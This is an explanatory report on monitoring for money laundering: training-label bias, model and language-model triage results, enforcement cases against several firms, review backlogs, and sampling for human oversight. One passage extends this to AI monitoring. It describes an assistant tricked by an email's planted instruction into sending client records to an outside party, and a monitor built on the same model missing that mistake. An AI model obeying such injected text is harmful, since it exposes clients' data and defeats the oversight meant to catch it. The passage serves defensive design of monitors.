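Suppose 1,000 of a bank's customers are laundering money. Of these, 600 use cash, which the bank's rules cover, and 400 use a payment app, which no rule covers. The rules flag all 600 cash launderers, and analysts report 480 of them. The bank trains a model on these decisions, and the model picks out 95% of the reported customers, or 456. The project team announces a detection rate of 95%, but the true rate is 456 out of 1,000, or about 46%. The team won't find the error by testing the model on newer decisions, because those come from the same rules and analysts.

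The model may even have learned to treat the app launderers as safe. To get enough innocent examples, teams can add customers who never triggered an alert and mark them all as innocent. The 400 would then go into the training data as examples of innocent customers, and the next customer who acted like them would get a lower score. TD Bank raised no alerts on domestic ACH payments for more than a decade, so training data built this way from its customers would have contained many misleading examples.

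Automatic closing adds to the problem each year because no analyst reads an alert that a model has closed, and the alert can enter next year's training data as one more innocent example. Below-threshold testing can interrupt this if the bank also samples activity that raised no alert and trains the model on what the analysts find. Staff referrals and police enquiries are also valuable labels because they don't depend on the rules. Nahimana and Gaba note that labels from confirmed reports arrive months after the event, by which time launderers may have changed their methods.

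Monitoring of AI use probably has the same problem, though this is an inference from how developers train alert-scoring models. If a bank's past alerts all came from searches for account numbers, a model trained on them would learn to find account numbers but not to flag an employee who described a client's divorce without naming the client.

### Results on simulated money

Banks can't publish customers' transactions, so researchers mostly test their models on simulated ones. In August 2026 Nahimana and Gaba used 9.5 million simulated transactions, of which about one in 1,000 was laundering, spread over 17 patterns. They trained their models on the earliest transactions and tested them on the latest 1.43 million, which included about 1,697 laundering transactions. The table compares their best single model, which uses decision trees, with a simple rule that flagged very large payments and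 payments between banks in different places. The counts in the last two rows are calculated from their published detection rates.

| Method | Alerts | Laundering caught | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 152,464 | 525 | 0.3% |
| Model, strict threshold | 72 | 64 | 89% |
| Model, top 1% of scores | about 14,300 | about 236 | 1.7% |
| Model, top 5% of scores | about 71,300 | about 580 | 0.8% |

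Nahimana and Gaba emphasise the second row, and calculate that the model would cut reviewers' work by about three orders of magnitude. But the strict threshold in that row misses 96% of the laundering, compared with 69% for the rule. The fourth row allows a fairer comparison, because there the model catches slightly more laundering than the rule with slightly less than half as many alerts. That is a real improvement, but more than 99% of the model's alerts are still wrong, and the rule was cruder than the ones many banks use.

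They also conclude that the model reliably caught large laundering payments, but their own counts don't support this. At the strict threshold, the model missed 51 laundering transactions of 50,000 or more and caught only 64 of any size, so it caught at most about 56% of the large ones.

The models that looked for unusual behaviour did worse. Limited to about one alert per 10,000 transactions, the autoencoder was right in 27% of its alerts and caught 2.5% of the laundering. The isolation forest, another model of this type, raised about 128 alerts, of which one was right. Combining six models did not help. The combination raised 65 alerts and caught 59 laundering transactions, five fewer than the best model alone.

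Language models have had a similar trial. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, April 2026) presents a system that decides whether to dismiss an alert, keep watching the customer or escalate. It first retrieves the relevant policy, customer details, transactions and similar past cases. The language model must cite one of these items for each claim, and a separate program sends its answer back if a citation doesn't exist or an amount is wrong. Finally, the system removes or changes a key piece of evidence and runs the model again to see whether the recommendation and the reasons change as they should.

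Their main dataset contains 20,000 synthetic alerts, which its creators generated from a statistical model of a real bank's data. For every 100 suspicious alerts, their results work out as follows:

| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Harmless alerts escalated with them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 78 | about 355 |
| Decision-tree model | 66 | about 91 |
| Network model | 71 | about 83 |
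| Language model alone | 60 | about 134 |
| Full language-model system | 75 | about 67 |

The language model performed worse than the decision trees until the researchers made it look up evidence. On its own, only 62% of the items it cited existed, compared with 98% for the full system. The full system's explanations were still not fully trustworthy, because it adjusted them properly only about three times in four when the researchers removed a key piece of evidence.

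The full system failed to escalate one suspicious alert in four. That might be acceptable if an analyst checked its work, but a bank would take a serious risk by letting it close alerts that no analyst had read. The system also outperformed the network model only by small margins, and Torres and colleagues do not name the language models they used or give error ranges.

Network analysis looks more promising when it covers many banks at once. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, tested this in *Project Hertha* on simulated data covering 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. Banks found 12% more illicit accounts when they also received findings from the whole payment system, and the improvement was 26% for kinds of behaviour that nobody had seen before. BIS compared these results with a modelled group of banks that each watched only their own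 accounts, so the size of the gain depends on how realistic that model was. The 12% is still more believable than the large gains vendors advertise, and it comes from better data rather than a cleverer way of scoring the same data.

Most results from real banks come from the banks themselves. HSBC has said that a system it developed with Google finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as its older one, with about 60% fewer false alarms. If HSBC had started from the large US banks' average of one report per 25 alerts, those ratios would raise the share of correct alerts from 4% to between 17% and 29%. Such a large improvement is plausible if the old rules were poor. But both companies benefit from a good result, and ratios without counts don't show how anyone checked what the new system misses.

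### Why synthetic results do not carry over

Someone who builds a simulator has to decide what laundering looks like. A model that does well on the simulator's data has learned to recognise the patterns the builder chose, but real launderers may behave differently. They also change their behaviour when a bank starts catching them, which the simulated launderers don't do.

Simulated data is cleaner as well. Nahimana and Gaba's set had no missing values and every label was correct, while a real bank's data has misspelt names, late corrections and suspicious activity reports that analysts shouldn't have filed. The simulated set also lacked details that matter in mobile money, such as which phone a customer used and which shop agent handled the cash. It covered about ten months, which is too short to show whether the model would still work after a few years. Data based on a real bank avoids some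 of these problems, but it can contain that bank's labelling errors.

The base rate may matter most. Redhead reported that less than 0.005% of monitored transactions end in a report, while about 0.12% of the simulated test transactions were laundering. Suppose a real bank's true base rate were 0.005%, and the model kept the same detection rate and false-positive rate. The share of correct alerts at the strict threshold would fall from 89% to about 25%. (Reports aren't proof of laundering, and a false-positive rate based on eight false alarms is very uncertain, so this shows only the direction of the change.)

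The same thing would happen to the language-model system. Its test alerts had already passed some filter, and if the simple rules did any better than chance, at most about 18% of those alerts were suspicious. If 18% were suspicious, the system's figures imply that it escalated about 15% of harmless alerts. In a bank where only 4% of alerts deserve a report, its precision would fall from 53% to about 18%.

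Nahimana and Gaba write that their method, but not their numbers, transfers to real platforms. They suggest running a new model beside the existing rules for three to six months, without letting it affect any decision. Such a trial would be a sensible condition for any system that will close alerts, including alerts about AI misuse.

### Community Federal Savings Bank

In May 2026 the OCC (2026) announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank, in Woodhaven, New York, for letting software close alerts. The bank's payment processing business had grown quickly since 2020 and included many cross-border payments. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

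According to the OCC, the bank had not properly adjusted its alert rules and thresholds to the risks of the growing business. The alerts that did appear went to an automated triage system with faulty logic, data and methodology. It closed alerts that it should have escalated, and so "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts". The OCC did not publish the percentage or the number of wrongly closed alerts. It also did not describe how the system worked, so the system may have used fixed rules rather than machine learning.

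A high rate of automatic closure can be good or bad, depending on which alerts the software closes. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 400 deserve a report, and its software closes 9,000. If the software is perfect, all 400 are among the 1,000 left for analysts, who avoid reading 9,000 alerts that didn't deserve a report. If it is no better than chance, it closes about 360 of the 400. The bank's monthly statistics would show a 90% closure rate in both cases.

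Someone has to read a sample of the closed alerts to tell the two apart. If an analyst reads 300 at random and finds nothing to report, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of wrongly closed alerts. That limit would still allow up to 90 missed reports among the 9,000 closed alerts, but it would rule out a figure near 360.

Community Federal's internal auditor might have called for such a test, but the OCC found that the auditor had missed the weaknesses in the AML programme and failed to test high-risk areas effectively. The bank also didn't understand what some of its customers did or why they were making payments, so a triage system that compares payments with a customer's expected activity would have had little to compare them with.

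The order requires the bank to employ enough trained staff and to hire an independent consultant to look for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported. The consultant must list every case in which the bank rejects a recommendation to file a report, with the bank's reasons. A spokesperson said the work was "well underway", according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*.

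### Classifiers for AI misuse

AI misuse classifiers score prompts much as these models score payments. The developer begins with a written policy on what users may not do, then collects or generates examples of prohibited and permitted use. Good training sets include permitted examples that resemble misuse, such as a compliance officer asking how criminals forge payslips. A model trained on these examples then scores each new piece of text. A firm can also give a general language model the policy and ask it whether a prompt breaks the rules. This usually costs more per prompt, but the firm can change what the monitor flags by editing the policy.

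A classifier that reads only the prompt can't detect whether the AI system refused. If it also reads the answer, it can distinguish a request for a fraudulent letter from a case where the system wrote one. Some misuse is apparent only over a whole session. A trader who asks for eight cheerful posts about a small company may be helping the marketing department, but that explanation is hard to believe after the fiftieth such request, each in the voice of a different investor. Reading whole sessions takes more compute, however, and the classifier can miss a few bad lines in a long, otherwise ordinary conversation.

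To save money, a firm can screen everything with a cheap classifier and send only the flagged items to a better one. Suppose the cheap one flags 5% of innocent prompts and the better one flags 1% of the innocent prompts it receives. At the invented bank, which handles 1,000,000 prompts a day, the first would flag about 50,000 innocent prompts and the second would reduce them to about 500. But the innocent prompts that reach the second classifier are the ones the first wrongly flagged, so they are harder to classify. If the second wrongly flags 10% of them, the bank will have about 5,000 false alarms a day.

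*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that classifiers designed to block help with chemical and similar weapons raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a separate test with machine-written prompts, the system stopped more than 95% of attempts to get forbidden answers. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of real traffic.

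The supplier measured these figures, but the next table is an inference from them. It uses the two refusal rates as false-positive rates in the precision formula for the invented bank, where 100 of the day's prompts are misuse, and assumes that both versions detect 95% of misuse. Refusal rates include correct refusals, so they slightly overstate the false-positive rates.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Correct alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share that are right |
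|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

The newer rate is good, and probably better than most banks' payment rules achieve, but five in six alerts would still be wrong. At 500 false alarms a day, a year of 250 working days would produce an average of 2.5 for each of the bank's 50,000 employees. If they fell at random, more than 90% of the staff would have at least one, but in practice they would fall mostly on people in compliance and fraud prevention.

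A bank also couldn't assume it would get these rates. The classifiers detect requests for help with weapons, which almost nobody at a bank makes. If one prompt in ten million were a real attempt, only about one alert in 5,000 would be correct, even at the lower rate. For the misuse a bank worries about most, such as leaked client data or help with a fraud, the rates could be much better or much worse. The bank would have to test the classifier on its own prompts, adding planted examples of misuse to estimate the detection rate.

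### What US model-risk guidance covers

US banking agencies have long published guidance on model risk, the danger of making bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. They revised it on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, good practice for a bank with an alert-ranking model would include:

- stating what the model is for, and testing it on data from outside its training set and from a later period;
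- having people with enough independence and authority challenge it, and validating it, generally before first use;
- comparing its outputs with what really happened;
- watching for decline as customers and products change;
- checking a vendor's model too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

The third item is the hardest in AML because a bank can usually compare the scores only with analysts' decisions. It is easier for a lender, which eventually finds out who repaid.

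The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. That leaves out banks like Community Federal unless their models are unusually risky. Fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them don't count as models under the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew a separate 2021 statement on models for AML systems.

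The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a decision-tree model that scores alerts, and probably a classifier that only scores prompts. It does not cover a language model that reads a customer's file and writes a verdict, even if that model does the same job and its errors are less predictable. The agencies still expect banks to manage such systems through their general risk management, and in April they promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI.

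In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative AI and agents. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. It bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. By that test, a simple program that closes alerts that no one has read should get more scrutiny than an advanced one that drafts notes.

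Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who watches and can step in. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Wrongly closed alerts are a good example of such events. But the framework sets no new requirements, so no US rule or guidance yet specifies how a bank must test a language model before letting it close alerts.

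### Cheap review and shared mistakes

Optimists argue that cheap machine review removes the staffing limit behind the failures at U.S. Bank. If a program can read an alert for one cent, the invented bank could review 10,000 alerts a day for $100 instead of $50,000. It could then set its alert threshold low enough to catch nearly everything, instead of choosing one to suit its staff.

Software can review far more alerts than people can, and this is a large benefit. Even a mediocre review of all the roughly 57,000 customers flagged at the bank in June 2013 would very likely have found more than the bank did by reviewing fewer than 100. Software's work is also easier to recheck than people's. A bank that finds a fault in its triage program can fix the program and rerun every old alert, provided the bank kept the records.

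But a low threshold helps only if the machine recognises what reaches it. In the earlier example, the invented bank's current threshold put 90 of the day's 100 cases of misuse in front of reviewers, and the stricter one put 70. Suppose a machine reviewer escalates 75% of real cases, the rate that Torres and colleagues measured on money-laundering alerts. With the current threshold and machine review, about 68 cases would get through to a person, slightly fewer than with the stricter threshold and no machine. (This assumes that the human reviewers would catch everything, which flatters them.)

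A machine's mistakes also tend to repeat. Twenty analysts have different habits, so a case that one closes too quickly might catch another's attention next month. If a program treats payments to freight companies as harmless, it will close every alert about them until someone notices. The people still in the process may not notice if they come to trust the scores.

This is a bigger problem when an AI system monitors another AI system. AML software has little in common with the payments it checks, but a bank might use the same supplier's model as both its staff assistant and its monitor. If the assistant reads an email containing a false instruction to send client records to an outside auditor and treats it as a genuine request from a manager, the same model may well make the same mistake when it reviews the log. This is an inference, and how often it happens will depend on the models. The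 Federal Reserve tells banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on common data, assumptions or methods.

The obvious remedy is a second monitor, but its value depends on how much its mistakes differ from the first one's. If each monitor misses 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of cases will get past both. If they miss the same cases, 10% will still get through, and the bank will have paid for a second monitor that catches nothing more. Buying the second monitor from another supplier should help, though models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text.

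A bank can use planted examples to measure how often both monitors miss the same cases. Suppose it runs 200 examples through both monitors, and each misses 20. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss about two of the same cases. If the bank finds 15, the second monitor is adding very little, and the money would be better spent on a person who reads a random sample of the alerts the first one closed.

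## Human review, backlogs and sampling

Software can rank alerts and close some of them, but banks still leave most of the difficult decisions to people. How well reviewers decide depends partly on how much time they have for each alert and partly on how many of their recent alerts were false alarms.

### What an analyst does with an alert

When the florist's alert reaches a Level 1 analyst, the analyst reads why the rule fired, checks what activity the florist told the bank to expect, and compares this fortnight's deposits with those of the past several months. The analyst then looks for earlier alerts on the account and checks where the money went. If an innocent explanation fits, the analyst writes a sentence or two and closes the alert. If not, a Level 2 analyst may spend hours finding out who owns the freight company. A report also needs a written account that a police officer can follow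 without seeing the bank's systems.

Analysts can review an alert faster if it includes the reasons it was raised. Nahimana and Gaba give the example of an account whose hourly activity rose sixfold before it paid seven new recipients within thirty minutes. An analyst can check that against the ledger almost at once, whereas a score of 0.87 alone leaves the analyst to guess what triggered the alert.

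Banks rarely publish how long reviews take, but the data in the Bank Policy Institute's survey is enough to estimate a rough upper limit. Its 19 banks had about 14,000 AML staff, who would work about 28 million hours a year, and they reviewed about 16 million alerts. If the staff had done nothing else, they would have spent an average of an hour and three quarters on each alert. The true average must be well below this, since the same people also checked customers, wrote reports and tested systems. The review times of five and ten minutes used for the invented bank are assumptions.

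Second-level review adds less protection than it appears to, because Level 2 analysts see only what Level 1 sends them. They can correct a needless escalation but not a wrong closure. One example is a health-care pilot in Utah, where the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions and its own physicians check the results. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals. A second physician reviewed the rest, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

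Out of 100 renewals, the first physician questioned nine, and the second agreed with the AI on about six of those. These results don't test the 91 renewals that the first physician approved. Because a renewal counts as appropriate if either physician approves it, a second opinion can raise the score but not lower it.

To find wrongly closed alerts, a bank has to reread closed alerts. Suppose Level 1 reviewers at the invented bank wrongly clear 18 of the 90 real cases they see each day. A quality checker who rereads 5% of the closed alerts, about 50 a day, will find roughly one of the 18. This catches very few of the missed cases, but after a month the checker will have found about 18 mistakes in 1,000 files, enough to estimate the error rate and see which analysts or alert types the mistakes come from.

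### How a small shortage becomes a large backlog

The invented bank receives about 1,090 alerts a day, and its 20 reviewers clear 960. The remaining 130 are only 12% of the total, and a manager could easily attribute them to a busy week. After 250 working days, the backlog reaches 32,500 unread alerts. If reviewers take the oldest first, a new alert then waits 34 working days, or nearly seven weeks. With 8% of alerts correct, the backlog contains about 2,700 cases of misuse.

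Hiring three more reviewers stops the backlog from growing but barely reduces it. Twenty-three reviewers can clear 1,104 alerts a day, which leaves room for only 14 old ones, so clearing the backlog would take more than nine years. To clear it in six months, the bank would need 29 reviewers. These figures assume that nobody takes a holiday. If each of the 23 is away for a tenth of the year, the backlog starts growing again.

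A bank can make the delay hard to see by working on the newest alerts first. Most alerts then get a prompt decision, and the average age of the alerts closed each month is low, while the 32,500 old ones remain unread. The age of the oldest unread alert is a better number to give the board.

Managers have several ways to close the gap without hiring, and each has a price:

- **Overtime** would take 65 minutes a day from each of the 20 reviewers. People can do that for a month, but after a year the bank should expect tired reviewers and resignations.
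- **Faster reviews** need no budget at all. Cutting each review from ten minutes to 8.8 would clear the whole daily intake. But if the hurry makes reviewers miss another 5% of the real cases, the bank loses four or five a day and its statistics improve.
- **Contractors** add capacity quickly but don't know the bank's customers, and someone who does know them has to stop reviewing to train and check them.
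- **Bulk closing** removes the backlog in an afternoon, along with the 2,700 cases in it.

Bulk closing can still be right for part of a backlog, such as thousands of duplicates from a faulty rule, but the bank should review a random sample first. In a sample of 300 from the invented bank's backlog, reviewers would expect to find about 25 real cases, so the bank could not close the whole backlog in bulk.

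### Block

Block runs Cash App, a payment app with about 54 million monthly active accounts in mid-2023. In a 2025 consent order, the New York State Department of Financial Services found that Block had about 18,000 unreviewed alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020. If that growth took two years, Block fell behind by about 300 alerts each working day. Keeping up would have taken six or seven more reviewers at ten minutes an alert, or 38 at an hour each. Block's review times aren't public, and the backlog probably grew unevenly, but a shortage of that size would have been cheap to fix early on.

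The department gave two causes. Block failed to predict how many alerts Cash App's new customers would generate, and its new monitoring tools raised more alerts. A firm that buys a better detector for AI misuse may also face more alerts.

Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from the alert to recommend whether to file a report. Between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before a case investigation began. Filing took 129 days on average and sometimes more than a year. The 30-day US filing deadline didn't prevent these delays, because it doesn't cover the time an alert spends in the queue.

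Block's alert queue also left out some activity that belonged in it. When Block used data from one of its vendors, it raised no alert on a bitcoin transfer unless the receiving wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected with terrorism, a threshold it had no risk analysis to support.

The published order doesn't give the number of reports that came out of the 169,000 alerts. If Block's alerts produced one report for every 25, as those of the large US banks did, about 6,800 reports were waiting in the backlog. That estimate is based on other firms' customers, and Cash App's could have been better or worse. Block paid $40 million to settle these and other failings. Regulators said it had left the backlog unaddressed for a significant period, according to American Banker's *New York fines Block for Cash App anti-money-laundering lapses*.

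### Coinbase

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, outgrew its review team even faster. Its transaction activity in November 2021 was 25 times that of January 2020, according to Payments Dive. If alerts grew in proportion, a team just large enough to review every alert in January 2020 could have reviewed only 4% of them in November 2021. The backlog passed 100,000 alerts in late 2021.

Coinbase then hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" the backlog, as the same New York regulator put it in a January 2023 settlement. That left about 100 alerts per contractor. A contractor could have spent an hour on each alert and finished in under three weeks, so a staff shortage can't explain the problems that followed. The regulator found that Coinbase had supervised the contractors too little and hadn't made sure they attended their training.

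An outside audit firm later checked about 73,000 alerts that three of the contractors had cleared. More than half failed, according to JD Supra's account of the order. One contractor failed on 96% of the alerts sampled, and another on 73% of a sample of one kind of alert. It is unclear whether the contractors were people or companies, but companies seem more likely, because three people would each have had to close about 200 alerts a day for six months, or one every two and a half minutes.

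A reviewer can reach the right answer but fail a quality check for not recording why, so a failed check doesn't necessarily mean a missed crime. The bank or exchange still can't rely on a closure that fails the check, so it has to pay for another review. Coinbase had to have thousands of alerts reread, according to Willkie (2023).

Problems with the contractors' work had surfaced by March 2022. Schulte Roth & Zabel (2023) note that Coinbase did not tell the regulator until July, although it had agreed in February to report such problems as they arose. During those months, anyone judging the work by the size of the backlog would have thought it was succeeding.

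FX News Group's *Coinbase reaches $100 million settlement with New York DFS* reports that the regulator linked Coinbase's weak controls to examples of fraud, possible money laundering, potential drug trafficking and suspected activity related to child sexual abuse material. The regulator didn't publish how many such cases the second reading of the alerts found, so U.S. Bank's look-back, which led to one late report for every 11 alerts, is still a better guide to what unread alerts can contain. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and promised to spend another $50 million on compliance.

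### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

Even a trained reviewer with enough time may do worse when real cases are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. The rare tools were no harder to see, but the volunteers had learned to expect nothing and stopped looking sooner.

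Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, and missed 12%.

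About 8% of the invented bank's alerts are correct, which is close to the rate in the volunteers' middle condition. The miss rates won't carry over directly, because the volunteers spent seconds looking for a shape in a picture, while an alert reviewer reads records and can look things up. Some of the volunteers' misses may also have been hasty keypresses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect of rarity on misses largely disappeared once people could take back their last answer, though Wolfe's group later found that it persisted in a harder task. A button that reopens the last alert would be easy to try.

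Airports deal with the problem by adding fictional weapons to some of the X-ray images that screeners inspect. A bank could put 100 planted cases a day into its queue, which would raise the share of real-looking cases from 8% to 16% and also measure reviewers' performance. Reviewing the planted cases would take about two reviewers' time.

A machine's wrong recommendation can also mislead human reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

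Suppose an alert-scoring system correctly recommends escalating 75 of 100 alerts that warrant it, and reviewers accept those recommendations. If reviewers also escalate 46% of the 25 the system missed, they catch about 86 in total, compared with the 80 or so that a decent reviewer might catch alone. If they escalate only 20% of the missed alerts, the total is 80, no better than the reviewer alone. The example uses rates from one medical task with an unusually high share of bad advice, so the numbers are only illustrative. However, experience seems to matter a good deal, and firms tend to give first-level review to their least experienced staff. Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the system's recommendation would probably help, but it would slow reviews.

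### Who reads flagged prompts

Judging by how banks and hospitals divide work on leaks and misconduct, they usually send flagged prompts to compliance, IT security or the privacy officer. Firms don't publish staffing figures or review times for this work, and suppliers publish little more. In *Helping People When They Need It Most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that a "small team" trained on its usage policies reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, but didn't say how many people are on it.

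A regulated firm may also have no human reviewer at its AI supplier. According to its documentation as of 2025, Microsoft let approved customers of its Azure OpenAI service switch off human review of their flagged prompts. A hospital has good reason to ask for this, since Microsoft's reviewers would otherwise see patients' details, but it then has to review the flagged prompts itself.

Reviewers at the AI supplier and reviewers at its customer need different knowledge. A supplier's reviewer sees many customers and may recognise a fraud script from last month. A hospital's reviewer knows that a ward clerk has no reason to ask for a list of patients on opioids, a request that looks like ordinary hospital work to the supplier. If the AI is an agent, both reviewers must also be able to follow a log of its actions. Few compliance officers have had to learn to read such logs, and few engineers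 know what a broker is allowed to tell a client.

AI reviews may take longer than payment reviews. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 2,400 words in ten minutes, which is enough for a short conversation but only a small part of a 60-page contract. Evidence can also be lost while alerts wait in a backlog. If a supplier deletes prompts after 30 days and the firm keeps no copy, the prompts will be gone by the time someone reviews a seven-week-old alert.

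### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah began testing a more deliberate use of human reviewers in October 2026. Its pilot lets an AI system from Nolla Health write initial acne prescriptions for adults, choosing only from approved topical treatments. The reviewers look for the AI's errors rather than misuse, but they face the same decision about how much to read.

Oversight loosens in three stages, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describe these stages differently. The ABC News article quotes the company's own post.

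| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | ABC News, quoting the company |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Two physicians independently approve each one |
| Up to about 500 patients | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, daily | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a sample each week | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect |

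The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for its own monitoring and lets auditors vetted by the state check its data. The company's terms of service cannot exclude liability for harm the AI causes, which gives it a reason to monitor well.

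Utah has used similar stages before. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says Doctronic's physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals as they happened and the next 1,000 afterwards. The state's page on Legion Health's renewal pilot gives the same numbers, but for requests rather than patients, followed by monthly random samples.

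Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such staged designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous", and in April Utah's medical licensing board asked for Doctronic's pilot to stop. But reviewing every prescription indefinitely would remove most of the saving, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that a physician who has already approved thousands of routine prescriptions might not read the next one closely. The safety of the staged approach depends on what the early stages can detect.

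### How rare an error a sample can find

If an error occurs at rate *r* and a reviewer checks *n* random cases, the chance of meeting it at least once is:

**chance = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

| Error rate | 100 cases | 500 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

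An error that affects one patient in 20 will therefore almost certainly show up in the first 100 acne patients, but one that affects one in 1,000 probably will not. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for a drug that can kill.

The 95% target is also a loose test when few cases are reviewed. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. Physicians disagree with each other too, as Doctronic's did, so some of the five disagreements may be due more to the reviewer than to the AI.

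In the last stage, the number of cases reviewed matters far more than the percentage. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample contains 100. Over the roughly nine months left in the pilot, physicians would check 900 and have a 59% chance of seeing an error that affects one patient in 1,000. If the system writes only 100 a month, they would check 90, and the chance falls to 9%. A fixed minimum, such as 100 cases a month or all of them if there are fewer, would avoid this.

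This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A physician who misses 30% of errors, as the radiologists did in their ordinary work, would have to review about 4,300 cases rather than 3,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing an error that occurs in one case in 1,000.

### Random samples or flagged items

Reviewing flagged items catches far more misuse than reviewing random ones. The invented bank's reviewers find about 79 real cases in the 960 alerts they read each day. If they read 960 random prompts a day instead, they would find about one case every ten days.

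But a firm that reviews only flagged items will find only the kinds of trouble its detector can pick up. In the acne pilot, a patient who gets a rash may report it and so trigger a review. A patient whose cream doesn't work may simply delete the app, and a physician would then review that prescription only if it fell in the random sample. The company's version of the third stage sensibly covers both flagged cases and a random sample.

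How to divide the work depends on how common the problem is. A modest random sample will catch prescribing errors that affect a few patients in a hundred, but not misuse that occurs in one prompt in 10,000. To check for misuse that rare, a bank should take its random samples from places where mistakes are more concentrated, such as closed alerts, items just under the threshold, and the first weeks of a new tool or agent. If the invented bank moved one of its 20 reviewers to this work, another 48 alerts a day would go unread, including about four real cases. The bank should hire a replacement if it can, but without the samples it would have no way of noticing if its other 19 reviewers started to close alerts the way Coinbase's contractors did.

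## Reports to the authorities

When a bank's reviewers decide an alert is serious enough, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) and usually doesn't learn what happens to it. US firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the fiscal year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Three years earlier the total was 4.3 million.

British firms filed 866,616 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to March 2025. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* puts the previous year's total at about 872,000 and the peak, in 2021–22, at about 901,000. Banks and payment firms file most of the reports. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* lists 141,457 from electronic money and payment firms, about 2,200 from solicitors and 890 from estate agents. Criminals also launder money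 through houses and law firms, so these counts probably depend more on which firms have monitoring software than on where laundering happens.

### Who can search the reports

A SAR goes into a FinCEN database, along with more than 20 million cash reports a year. Teams of prosecutors and agents read some new SARs from their own districts, but most use of the database begins with a search for a name, an account or an address.

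In fiscal year 2025, 464 agencies could search the database directly, and their users ran about 2.5 million searches with FinCEN's own tool. Some federal agencies ran another 61.4 million through their own systems. Software probably ran many of these, but FinCEN doesn't give a breakdown.

According to Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026), 11 agencies held complete copies of FinCEN's data as of 2019. They had given about 35,000 people access to these copies, compared with about 14,000 outside users who searched FinCEN's database directly. FinCEN had kept no record of why it began providing copies or how it had judged each agency's request, and it had never checked whether the agencies still needed them. It accepted the inspector general's recommendations and says it now requires a reassessment every five years.

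These lapses matter because a SAR records a suspicion about a named person who may be innocent. That person, like the florist in the earlier example, can't find out that the report exists and so has no way to correct it.

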